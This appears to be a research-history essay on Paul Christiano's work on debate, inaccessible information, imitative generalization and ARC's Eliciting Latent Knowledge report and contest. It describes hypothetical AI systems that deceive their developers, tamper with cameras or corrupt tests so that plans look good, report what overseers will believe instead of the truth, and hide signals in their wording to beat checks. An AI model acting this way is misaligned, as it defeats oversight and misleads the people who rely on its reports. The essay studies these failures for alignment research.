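In December 2020, about a month before Christiano left OpenAI, he and Barnes reported in *Debate update* that they could not fix a problem with debate. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where the error is.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that computers can easily show to be a product of smaller numbers, though nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a suitable number X and claims that it has no prime factors below X and none above X. One claim must be false. The honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge who knows that factoring is hard.

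A version from formal logic works for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks some unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the error is in the second claim, and if A is false, it is in the first. The debater can split each claim again in the same way using further unrelated statements. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so both debaters think each claim has about a 99.9% chance of being true. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the error.

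The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones get long too. Two of the honest physics arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

This removed most of the promise that the PSPACE theorem held for debate, because the theorem assumes that debaters can find any error that exists. If their computing power is limited, the judge can mostly trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out and check in full. Debate could still help with arguments too long for a person to check unaided. But it could not do what Barnes and Christiano had hoped, which was to let a judge trust an enormous argument after looking at one path through it. They expected amplification to have the same weakness, because a person may split a question into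 smaller ones that the model can't answer, and such a split can look just like a good one.

The evidence comes from a few people arguing about one kind of problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) described the experiments as small-scale. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Some years before the experiments, Irving had pointed out that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that a dishonest person can cause this deliberately, in ordinary language, without the argument looking suspicious.

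### Inaccessible information

By then Christiano had already described a more basic limit in *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), posted in June of that year. He imagined a model that predicts what someone called Alice will say next. The model may predict well by working out what Alice is thinking. Its developers can check its predictions of her words, but not its claims about her thoughts. He called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on what they can check would also report it, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, what a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money the customer really has may not be.

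Splitting questions does not help much when a model's knowledge comes from fitting large amounts of data. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a civilisation that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. Its engineers train a network on several hundred days of planetary positions, and the network then predicts later positions very accurately. Nobody there could justify those predictions through steps a person can check, so the main reason to believe them is that the network has been right before. Human intuition is often like this. Someone may be right that a colleague dislikes them, but have no proof beyond years of being right about such things.

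The developers could try training the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent. Two very different policies would do well. One reports what the model has inferred about Alice, and the other gives the answer it predicts the developers will find most convincing. Christiano thought training might well produce the second policy, because a model that predicts people well already has most of what it needs to predict its developers, but needs extra machinery to put its knowledge of Alice into words. As long as both policies earn the same reward, the developers have little control over which one they get. ARC's first problem was essentially how to get the honest policy, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set it out eleven months after Christiano left OpenAI.

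Developers could refuse to use any knowledge they can't check, but Christiano expected them to lose out to competitors who did use it. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on short-term figures. Such a company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its software become impossible to maintain, since neither would show up in the figures.

In a June 2020 post, Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own. He still called amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". He described his argument as informal and thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a way around it. He had not given up on the approach, but he had already stated the problem he would later work on instead.

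### Imitative generalization

Christiano proposed a fix in mid-2020, which he first called "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which grew out of work with him at OpenAI, starts from the fact that developers can train a model only on questions people can answer. The model's answers to other questions then depend on whatever the network happens to have learned. Imitative generalization would replace that hidden learning with something people can read.

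Ordinary training searches for network weights that fit the data. Imitative generalization searches for a text z that helps people to predict the data. In simplified form, the search tries to maximise

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how probable people think the text is before they see the data. The sum measures how well they predict each observation yᵢ from its circumstances xᵢ using the text. In the planets example, a text that states the law of gravity should do well on both. People could then use the same text to work out the path of a spacecraft, which the training data did not cover.

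Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vague text about the sky scores −20 for plausibility and −500 for prediction, for a total of −520. A more detailed text about gravity scores −60 and −300, for a total of −360, so the search selects it. For anything like a modern AI system, the text would be far too long for one person to read, so people would need amplification or debate to assess it. The search would also be very difficult, and the proposal never became a complete algorithm.

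In Christiano's story of how it could fail, a system learns to predict video from security cameras. The best text might describe the world entirely in terms of atoms, with a rule for reading the camera's pixels off their positions. People could use it to predict every frame, but they could not tell whether an intruder had tampered with the camera, because the text would not mention intruders or cameras. A further page explaining which atoms make up the camera would lower the text's plausibility by, say, 5 points without improving any prediction, so the search would leave it out.

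He then realized that his story was impossible as first told, because a simulation of every atom can't include the computer that runs it. But he decided that a coarser model built from concepts people don't share could probably arise, and that it would cause the same trouble. He published this account of how imitative generalization fails in *My research methodology* in March 2021, two months after leaving OpenAI. The problem that the method was meant to solve dates from his time at the company.

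### What OpenAI contributed

Christiano did too much theory at OpenAI for the strong form of the constraining explanation to be true, but the weak form is still possible. None of this work needed much compute, so the enabling explanation must depend on something else OpenAI provided.

OpenAI contributed mainly people and paid time. Irving led the work on debate, and Buck Shlegeris did his part of the amplification paper while he worked there. Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang were the main researchers on the physics debates for half a year. Contractors took part as debaters, and William Saunders built the web interface for the later debates. The published accounts do not give a budget. Such human experiments could also be done outside a large AI company. Ought, a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, was studying how people could solve hard problems by dividing them up. OpenAI's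 advantage was probably that so many people interested in these questions already worked there.

The research-results explanation fits this evidence best, because Christiano had identified the central difficulty by June 2020 and the debate experiments had run into a related one by December. Neither result depended on access to GPT-3, so he might have reached both somewhere else, though perhaps more slowly without Irving and Barnes. But the results don't explain why he chose theory in particular. Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* that ideas like imitative generalization were probably better investigated "through ML experiments or theoretical research" than through more debates between people, and OpenAI would have been a good place for the ML experiments.

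## Leaving OpenAI and the method Christiano adopted

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and explained why in several places over the next two years.

### The reasons he gave

At the end of April 2021, Christiano gave the fullest account of why he left OpenAI, replying to a reader who asked why several people had left at about the same time. He said he had left largely to return to more conceptual and theoretical questions, as he had expected to do. He thought OpenAI was not the best place for such work, for "a variety of reasons" that he did not list. He added that he would probably have moved earlier if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

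The remark about Irving is the most direct evidence that Christiano's duties held him back, but the delay was probably no more than about a year and a half, since Irving was still working on the physics debates in the second half of 2019.

The other departures influenced when Christiano left. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI were leaving, some of them to found Anthropic, so he had less reason to stay and more reason to work with people outside. The departures also led OpenAI to reorganise its safety work, and he felt this was an unusually good time to hand over his team, though he admitted that this feeling "might have been a rationalization".

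Christiano told TIME in 2023 that his biggest reason for leaving OpenAI was that he wanted to return to theory, which he considered his natural comparative advantage. He had spent four years on empirical research largely because he could help it get started at OpenAI and build some basic things he thought ought to exist. He had also thought a little about influence on policy. He believed AI companies would need outside pressure to behave responsibly, and he saw value in having people "who aren't seen as lab partisans".

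In 2021 he also explained why he had stayed as long as he did. He wanted OpenAI to have a strong team that applied the best available alignment methods to its most capable models. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because companies did a poor job of it under pressure, even if the problem was not especially hard. If alignment needed big new ideas, someone would still have to test and adopt them. After he left, the team continued under Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do this work.

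When another reader asked which work he was most proud of, he named two candidates. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The other was theoretical work that went from approval-directed agents to iterated amplification, then to a clear understanding of amplification's limits and the project he had just started. OpenAI was essential to the RLHF work as he described it, since that work included persuading people there. The theoretical work began before he joined and continued after he left.

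### How far his account can be trusted

Christiano made all of these statements after he left OpenAI. Their consistency mostly shows that he had settled on an explanation.

He also had reasons to be tactful. ARC was testing models for OpenAI by 2023, and he told TIME that his reasonable relationships with people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made this easier. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. "I wanted to do theory" is a polite reason for leaving a job, and the "variety of reasons" he did not list could have included complaints. His account is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI did not constrain him. The remark about Irving becomes somewhat more credible, because he had no obvious reason to invent it.

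Christiano's most informative statements are in the comments on *My research methodology*, which he posted in March 2021. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had asked what made him start working on a different algorithm. Christiano replied that his story was "definitely not" that he was returning to theory because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. He said he had paused theory to help get applied work going. This counts against research results as the reason he left, though they could still explain which problem he chose.

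In the same discussion he wrote that his theoretical views had started changing more slowly, largely because he had moved towards applied work in 2016. By early 2018 he thought amplification needed more fundamental ingredients, and he discussed this at OpenAI, mostly with Irving. Now that he was concentrating on theory, he expected to find the flaws in his latest idea much sooner than he would have while doing applied work.

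Applied work did slow Christiano's theoretical work, as the weak form of the constraining explanation implies. But he had deliberately turned to applied work before he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI itself seems to have constrained him mainly towards the end, when he had to manage a team he had not planned to run.

Christiano's reasons for staying support the enabling explanation, since he could only build a team around OpenAI's most capable models at OpenAI. He also said in 2021 that applied experience had made him a lot better at machine learning theory by giving him a better sense of which assumptions were reasonable in practice. But he thought he would have been better at either kind of work if he had done only that.

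### Looking for stories of failure

In *My research methodology*, Christiano set out to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most methods prevent this depends on what neural networks learn and how they behave in new situations. He wanted a training method that would prevent it regardless. The method also had to be competitive, meaning the resulting systems would be about as useful as ordinary ones and not much more expensive.

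He alternated between thinking of an algorithm that might work and trying to tell a plausible story in which it led to disaster. One such story was enough to reject the algorithm, even if the disaster was unlikely.

One of his examples is a system trained with human feedback. One network learns to predict what a set of cameras will record after each possible action. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second network learns to predict their ratings. The system then looks for a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

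In the failure story, the predicting network models the world more accurately than the raters do. One possible plan is to gain influence in ways that the network can predict but nobody watching would notice, and then use it to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than footage of any future that could really happen, so the system chooses the plan that produces the fake.

Christiano then adds details to see whether the story still makes sense. Suppose the developers want the system to design a computing cluster. It could open a security hole by changing some configuration files, and send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker could then corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano did not know whether or when anything like this would happen, though he thought it was pretty likely eventually. He rejected the algorithm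 because he could not rule the story out.

In his 2021 interview with AXRP, he said these stories usually include a rough sketch of the program a network might be running, a description of a simplified world in which that program does well, and an assumption about training. A typical assumption is that training finds the simplest program that reaches a given score. He then tries to design a training objective that would produce a better-behaved program in the same world.

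A commenter on the methodology post compared this with a standard technique for writing programs automatically. The aim is to find an algorithm A that is safe in every plausible world W:

∃A ∀W: Safe(A, W)

Christiano cannot check every algorithm in every possible world, so he keeps a short list of difficult worlds. He picks an algorithm that is safe in all of them, looks for a new world where it fails, adds that world to the list and starts again. In automatic programming, a computer can sometimes prove that no such world is left, but Christiano has to rely on failing to think of one, which is much weaker evidence.

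What he does next depends on where the search stands:

| State of the search | Next step |
|---|---|
| He has no failure story for a family of algorithms | Try to tell one that defeats the whole family |
| He still can't find one | Make the algorithm more precise, which makes flaws easier to find |
| A precise algorithm has no known failure story | Implement it and see how it works |
| Every known algorithm fails | Design a new one to handle the existing stories |
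| He has no new ideas | Check the stories for contradictions, or combine them into an argument that alignment may be impossible |

Only the third row requires an experiment, and most algorithms fail well before reaching it. A large experiment in 2021 would also have revealed little about the camera story, because the failure requires a model that understands things its raters cannot. Christiano also thought the problem looked much the same for neural networks as for a random search through possible programs, so he did not expect discoveries about neural networks to change it much.

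The work was not always fast, however. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had spent three months on a single case.

Losing access to OpenAI's models also does not explain why Christiano adopted this way of working. He was still at OpenAI when he published *Inaccessible Information*, which was already a failure story for amplification and related methods. This counts against the version of the enabling explanation in which theory replaced experiments he could no longer run.

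### Can alignment be solved on paper?

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He admitted the upper figure came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier, he had found the problem much harder. He thought people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out clearly why they can't. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, and he saw some hope that alignment could rely on such algorithms too.

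Christiano knew that most of his colleagues disagreed. In 2021 he said their usual view was that he would probably not succeed, but they were glad he was trying. Some expected him to work for years without making progress and then give up.

Others doubted that pen and paper were the right tools. In *My research methodology*, Christiano conceded that even a convincing algorithm would probably depend on quantities that only experiments can measure. A developer might know that safe training costs more than ordinary training by some fixed factor without knowing what the factor is. On a $100 million training run, a factor of 1.01 would add $1 million, while a factor of 101 would add $10 billion. Someone would also have to write and debug the code, collect the data and deal with all the ways in which real training differs from the idealised version. He expected applied work to be larger than the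 theory "by orders of magnitude", even if the theory succeeded.

He therefore wanted both kinds of work to go on at once. Teams needed practice with real systems, and experiments might turn up problems or helpful facts that nobody had thought of. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He later told AXRP that when he worked on theory, it was not always because he thought theory was the dominant approach. He thought both kinds of work were needed and that he was better suited to theory, so his move to ARC is weak evidence that he had lost faith in the kind of work he did at OpenAI.

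This reply is a good answer to the charge that he was neglecting experiments, but a weaker one to doubts that the theoretical search could succeed. In an early version of the post, Christiano called egregious misalignment a strange and extreme failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that it was what anyone should expect from the methods people could actually write down. When another commenter pointed out that real bridges rarely collapse even though most possible designs would, Yudkowsky answered that nobody could yet sketch a bridge that would stay up.

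Christiano changed the wording but kept the intuition. He compared the failure to a computer that opens a compressed file and starts sending its owner's keystrokes to a stranger. Careful programmers should be able to prevent this, though it may well happen if nobody takes precautions. But programmers already know a lot about preventing such attacks, while nobody knew how to prevent egregious misalignment. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to doubt the 50%, but it doesn't show that looking for failure stories is a bad way to search.

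Shah liked the approach but did not see what counted as a failure story. He could always object that developers can't fully control what a system learns, and that it might behave badly in some situation they had not considered. Christiano wanted the story to explain what the system had learned and why that led to disaster. He would add details until he either found a contradiction or felt fairly sure that the rest could be filled in. Christiano agreed that this took judgment, and Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce that judgment. This was a problem for someone about to hire a team, because researchers who disagreed about what was plausible would reject different algorithms.

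Christiano had used cryptography as an example of a field that began with informal stories about how secrets leak and only later found exact definitions. Wei Dai, who has worked on cryptography, asked why the field's history had not made him more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks that a real system's security proof does not cover, and that such gaps persist mainly because people give them low priority. He granted that he might become more pessimistic if he reviewed cases in which careful analyses had turned out to be wrong.

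Five years later, in *returning to arc*, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems made its researchers' work obsolete. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the later one is for a particular research programme that has a deadline and must produce methods that work on real models. He also wrote in 2026 that most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, and only a little at fundamentally new methods.

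### What ARC was supposed to become

In his April 2021 announcement, Christiano saw a good chance that his theoretical work would lead to big improvements in alignment within a few years, and that leading AI companies would use them. He wanted to build a small theory team. Over the medium term, he also planned to implement the team's ideas, help companies adopt them, and work on forecasting and strategy.

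When Christiano took readers' questions a few days later, he said he hoped to hire perhaps two researchers that year and, if things went well, to double ARC's size every year or two. He would be surprised if he wanted to stop at fewer than ten people. The first hires would probably work on theory, but he could also imagine doing enough theory on his own to change his mind about it and hire for something else.

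The plan depended on companies ARC had no part in running. Christiano wanted ideas that the companies could adopt straight away, and expected to persuade them by publishing, talking to their staff and helping with implementation. He also meant to advise people who were pressuring the companies, which would have been awkward for an OpenAI employee.

Christiano told AXRP that by about the end of 2022 he would pretty much know whether his theoretical work was working, and could wind it down if it was not.

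## Eliciting latent knowledge: ARC's first problem

Christiano published ARC's first technical report in December 2021 with Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is about latent knowledge, which is information that a model has worked out to do its task but does not put in its output. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a way to train a model to report this information truthfully even when people can't check the answer.

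### A diamond, a camera and a thief

In the running example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors, locks and other machinery that nobody could operate by hand. Like the system in Christiano's camera story from March 2021, it forecasts the video that a plan would produce and looks for a plan whose video people would rate highly. The network that makes these forecasts is called the predictor.

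A search through enough complicated plans may turn up one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks perfect, but the predictor could hardly have forecast the picture correctly unless something in its calculations reflected the theft. The owners would like to have this latent knowledge.

The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on this. A sufficiently clever plan could get around the new cameras too, and the owners would have to keep adding more to stay ahead of their own security system. The researchers instead proposed adding a reporter, another network attached to the predictor's internal calculations that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was "no", the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

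### Two reporters with the same score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes what a reporter might compute by assuming that the predictor and the people watching both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of facts, called nodes, with arrows showing which facts depend on which. Anyone who observes some nodes can calculate the probabilities of the others' possible values.

The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The owners want a reporter that finds the diamond among the predictor's points and sets the person's node to match. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the **direct translator**. The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from only the forecast video and the actions, and gives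 that as its answer.

The owners can train a reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A small invented data set shows the trouble:

| Situation | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
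| A thief leaves a crooked photograph | Crooked photograph | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake image | Diamond | None, or "present" by mistake | Gone | Present |

Suppose the training data contain only the first three situations. Both reporters match every label, so each gives the labels a probability of 1, and after N examples

odds of translator to simulator = odds before training × (1/1)^N

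The odds of getting each reporter stay the same whether the owners use ten examples or ten million. Which reporter they get therefore depends on something other than the labels, such as which one the training program finds first.

Adding the fourth situation makes things worse if the fake fools the labellers. If one label in 1,000 is a mistake of this kind, a set of 10,000 labels contains ten that the simulator matches and the translator doesn't, and a set of 100,000 contains a hundred.

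Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical in which someone asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. A model that gives whichever answer people are most likely to believe will answer yes.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set errors in the labels aside and concentrated on the tie. They thought developers could make labelling mistakes rare, for example by having another AI system point out how a label might be wrong, or by penalising an answer only when people are sure another answer is better. They also reasoned that a method which favours the translator when the labels are perfect should tolerate a few mistakes.

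### Labels from people who know more

One way to tell the two reporters apart is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, while the translator gets it right.

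But a different bad reporter also gets it right. It imitates an ideally thorough person who checks all one hundred weaknesses. It fails only when the vault's own AI uses a trick that depends on something nobody knows, such as corrupting memory through an obscure property of transistors. The operator's labels can't cover such a trick, because the operator doesn't know about it.

AI assistants could teach people more, using amplification or debate. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that both work as well as anyone could hope, but points out that training a network to predict something can be much cheaper than training assistants to explain it. A network that predicts how proteins fold may cost far less than one that can also explain to a biologist why a particular protein folds that way. Because the method had to be competitive, the assistants could add only a little to the cost of training.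 On that budget they might never explain everything the predictor uses, and a reporter that imitates a well-assisted person would leave out the rest.

Imitative generalization, which Christiano proposed in 2020, was meant to close this gap. But he had already found that the text it selects might not mention diamonds or thieves at all, in which case people could not use it to label anything. The report calls the underlying difficulty an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts someone uses to describe the world. Most of the report is about how to match the predictor's concepts to human ones.

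### Penalties on the reporter's inner workings

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, developers can still try to tell them apart by how they arrive at those answers. They would add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training objective:

total loss = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since neither reporter makes errors, training should produce the one with the smaller penalty.

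**Penalising complexity** might favour the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to theirs. But the dictionary's length depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor represents every cell, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects with typical behaviour, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed.

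To detect such an object, the translator needs the exact pattern of its cells. This takes about 13 dictionary entries for an object of 13 cells and about a million for an object of a million cells. The simulator needs only the rule for how the object behaves, and the length of that rule grows much more slowly with the object's size. Once objects are large enough, the simulator is therefore simpler than the translator.

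**Penalising slow reporters** runs into a similar problem, because checking a million cells also takes longer than checking 13. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the translator has to look at one in a thousand of them. The translator then needs 10¹⁰ steps, a hundred times as many as a simulator that can imitate a person in 10⁸. But the translator can reuse the hard reasoning the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to work out for itself what a person would conclude. If the training questions were hard enough, this could make the translator faster. However, it is difficult to find questions that are hard for the simulator but not for the translator. An encrypted message, for instance, would defeat both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of questions would work, and they considered this counterexample weaker than the ones before it.

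**Penalising dependence on downstream variables** relies on the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor may calculate that a thief takes the diamond well before it calculates what the camera will show at the end, when the fake screen in front of the lens tears and reveals the theft. The translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the video because its answer depends on whether a person will see the tear. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for every calculation the predictor has to make before the reporter can answer.

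In the counterexample, a more careful thief first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and steals the diamond later only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has tampered with the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he goes on to steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save computation by stopping as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. In this case, it would answer "present" before it is settled whether the diamond will be stolen.

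Another proposal relies on the translator being specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. If developers rearranged the predictor's internal concepts but kept its videos the same, the translator's answers would become nonsense, while the simulator's would not change. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A bad reporter could get around this by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This is easy if the predictor has a short description, which even an enormous predictor can have. The Game of Life, for example, has three rules and any number of cells.

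**Requiring consistency** means comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. In one of the report's examples, a harmless-looking action, X, secretly helps to corrupt the camera. After X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the video will show the diamond about 50% of the time. People know nothing about X, so they would give each explanation a 1% chance and find both equally likely when they see the diamond on camera.

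The simulator combines the predictor's 50% with the human's even split between tampering and a safe diamond. It reports each 25% of the time but almost never both together, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were unrelated, it would report both about 6% of the time (25% of 25%). The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. People could notice and penalise the simulator's odd pattern without understanding X.

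A better cheat could pass the check by starting with the simulator's answers and adjusting them until the suspicious pattern disappears. It would need to identify where people's expectations go wrong, and running the predictor many times to do this would be slow. But a model only twice the size of the human one might be enough to find the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human model, running that second model many times would often still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight". It needs more assumptions than the others, and it shows that such a cheat could exist, not that training would find it.

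### The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training strategies, and entrants did not have to solve the problem to win. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published earned at least $5,000. A strategy that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. The rules listed nine features of a hard case for strategies to handle, including the possibility that no later check would reveal the tampering because someone had connected the cameras and controls to a convincing simulation.

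The contest format suited people new to alignment, whom ARC hoped to attract. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended entering partly because the field was young enough to require little background, and because each entrant had to make only one move in a game with several worked examples.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round received 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the full $50,000.

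Several entrants noticed that the translator's answers change when a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, while the simulator's answers do not. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal numbers to choose at random among the stories that fit the video. These proposals earned at most an honourable mention.

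A better family of ideas rewarded answers that help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal numbers. Random answers should be of little help. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words, for example by using "certainly" to signal one thing and "yes" another. Entrants who limited the wording and required answers to be consistent with each other won prizes. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in its answers about things the camera footage can't settle. Events on the far side of the moon are an extreme example, and whether anyone has tampered with the camera is a more worrying one.

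Other entrants proposed penalising answers that flip when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth try the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The truth hardly changes from the ninth try to the tenth, but the simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "present". The proposal fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning, so truthful answers would flip too.

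Another group proposed compressing the predictor's state until a reporter could no longer reconstruct the video from it but could still answer questions. ARC replied that the most efficient compression might consist of what a person would believe. ARC was not sure a network could compute that compression, and it conceded that the idea made a bad reporter's job harder.

ARC considered the problem still open because it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals. It had also thought of most of the approaches before the contest. The contest is some evidence that the obvious ideas don't work in the worst case, although the entrants were hardly independent of ARC, since they started from its report and examples.

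### Would any of this happen in a real network?

The counterexamples describe networks that nobody has observed, and according to the contest rules, such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argued that a Bayes net plausibly describes some of what a network does. They thought it would be strange for a method to succeed on a messy network but fail on a tidy one, and expected the mess to make the problem harder if anything.

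They also gave a reason for studying the worst case. A method that works only while AI systems cannot outsmart people might fail soon after the systems can, with little warning and no time to develop another.

This is a good reason to want a worst-case solution, but a weaker reason to discard methods that lack one, since a method can have a counterexample on paper and still work on every network anyone trains. Christiano and colleagues partly accepted this. If asked to make a powerful system safe at short notice, they would have trained many different reporters, using the penalties they had rejected, and treated a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. Experiments are needed to find out how often the two kinds of reporter occur in practice. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later reported experiments of this kind with language models.

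A commenter under *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked why developers could not simply reward the predictor for using human concepts. Another replied that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, so developers who insisted on human concepts would lose out to those who did not. ARC wanted a solution that did not depend on everyone agreeing to accept weaker models. The difficulty is therefore partly economic, and its size depends on how much weaker those models would be, which nobody had measured.

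### What does a network know?

The report defines its problem in terms of what a model "knows" but gives no formal definition of knowledge, which critics could say leaves the central question unanswered. Christiano and colleagues argued that they did not yet need one, because every method they had considered failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew.

They did give criteria for such clear cases. The question has to concern something concrete whose effects people roughly understand. The model has to be able to predict how people use the relevant words, including in conversations about imaginary cases. Some feature of the model's calculations has to track the fact in question and improve its predictions because it tracks that fact. All three criteria are met when a diamond has been stolen and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a fake.

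Other cases have no clear answer. Suppose an AI system's model of the world contains viruses, but its users believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the users ask whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues leaned towards yes if the guests had caught flu, because something real explains the pattern the users call miasma, and towards no if someone had poisoned them. But they would not have counted either answer as a clear failure.

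Another commenter on the contest described two worlds in which people understand the question "Is there a diamond in the room?" differently. In one they are asking whether the diamond is there, and in the other whether they believe it is. If people can't construct a case where the two answers differ, both worlds will produce identical training data. The report's criteria can deal with this in principle, because people in the two worlds would talk differently about imaginary thefts, and a model that predicts their conversations would reflect the difference. But the training doesn't reward the reporter for using that information.

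The lack of a formal definition matters more for recognising success. Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have one until they had solved the problem, and in the meantime "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Someone could produce a method with no clear failures and be unable to prove that it works.

ARC hoped that truthful answers to plain questions would be enough for safety. In one scheme, a person considers possible versions of themselves tomorrow, asks the AI system whether each has eaten and is unharmed, and picks the one they would most trust with further decisions. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on, until someone far wiser can judge what should happen in the long run. The AI system would never have to say what a good future is. But an advertisement that slowly changed someone's values would pass this test, since nothing looks wrong at any step.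 ARC had only a rough idea of how to deal with that, by comparing the person with the versions of them who had seen other advertisements.

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What carried over from OpenAI

In June 2020, Christiano had already described a pair very like the translator and the simulator, using the example of a model that predicts what Alice will say. According to the report, ARC chose this problem because Christiano had explored the obstacles to debate and amplification and thought the most severe ones would remain even if both methods worked. This reason is what the research-results explanation predicts.

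However, these results were mostly arguments. According to the report, Christiano began with the worry that training might produce a capable system with goals of its own. He then tried to use imitative generalization to learn what such a system knows without building it, and found that people might not understand what they had learned. None of those steps required a large model. The problem also wasn't original to OpenAI or ARC. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, with working on the mismatch between human and machine concepts long before they did, and cite Yudkowsky's discussion of essentially the same counterexample. Christiano might have come to this problem at a university too, though the failure of debate made it more pressing.

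The report mainly added precision. It replaced a general worry about convincing answers with two specific programs and tested a series of penalties against them. It also corrected Christiano's 2020 assumption that the bad policy would borrow what the model already knew about people. In 2021 he and his co-authors argued that a reporter could build its own model of people from scratch, so preventing the borrowing would not be enough.

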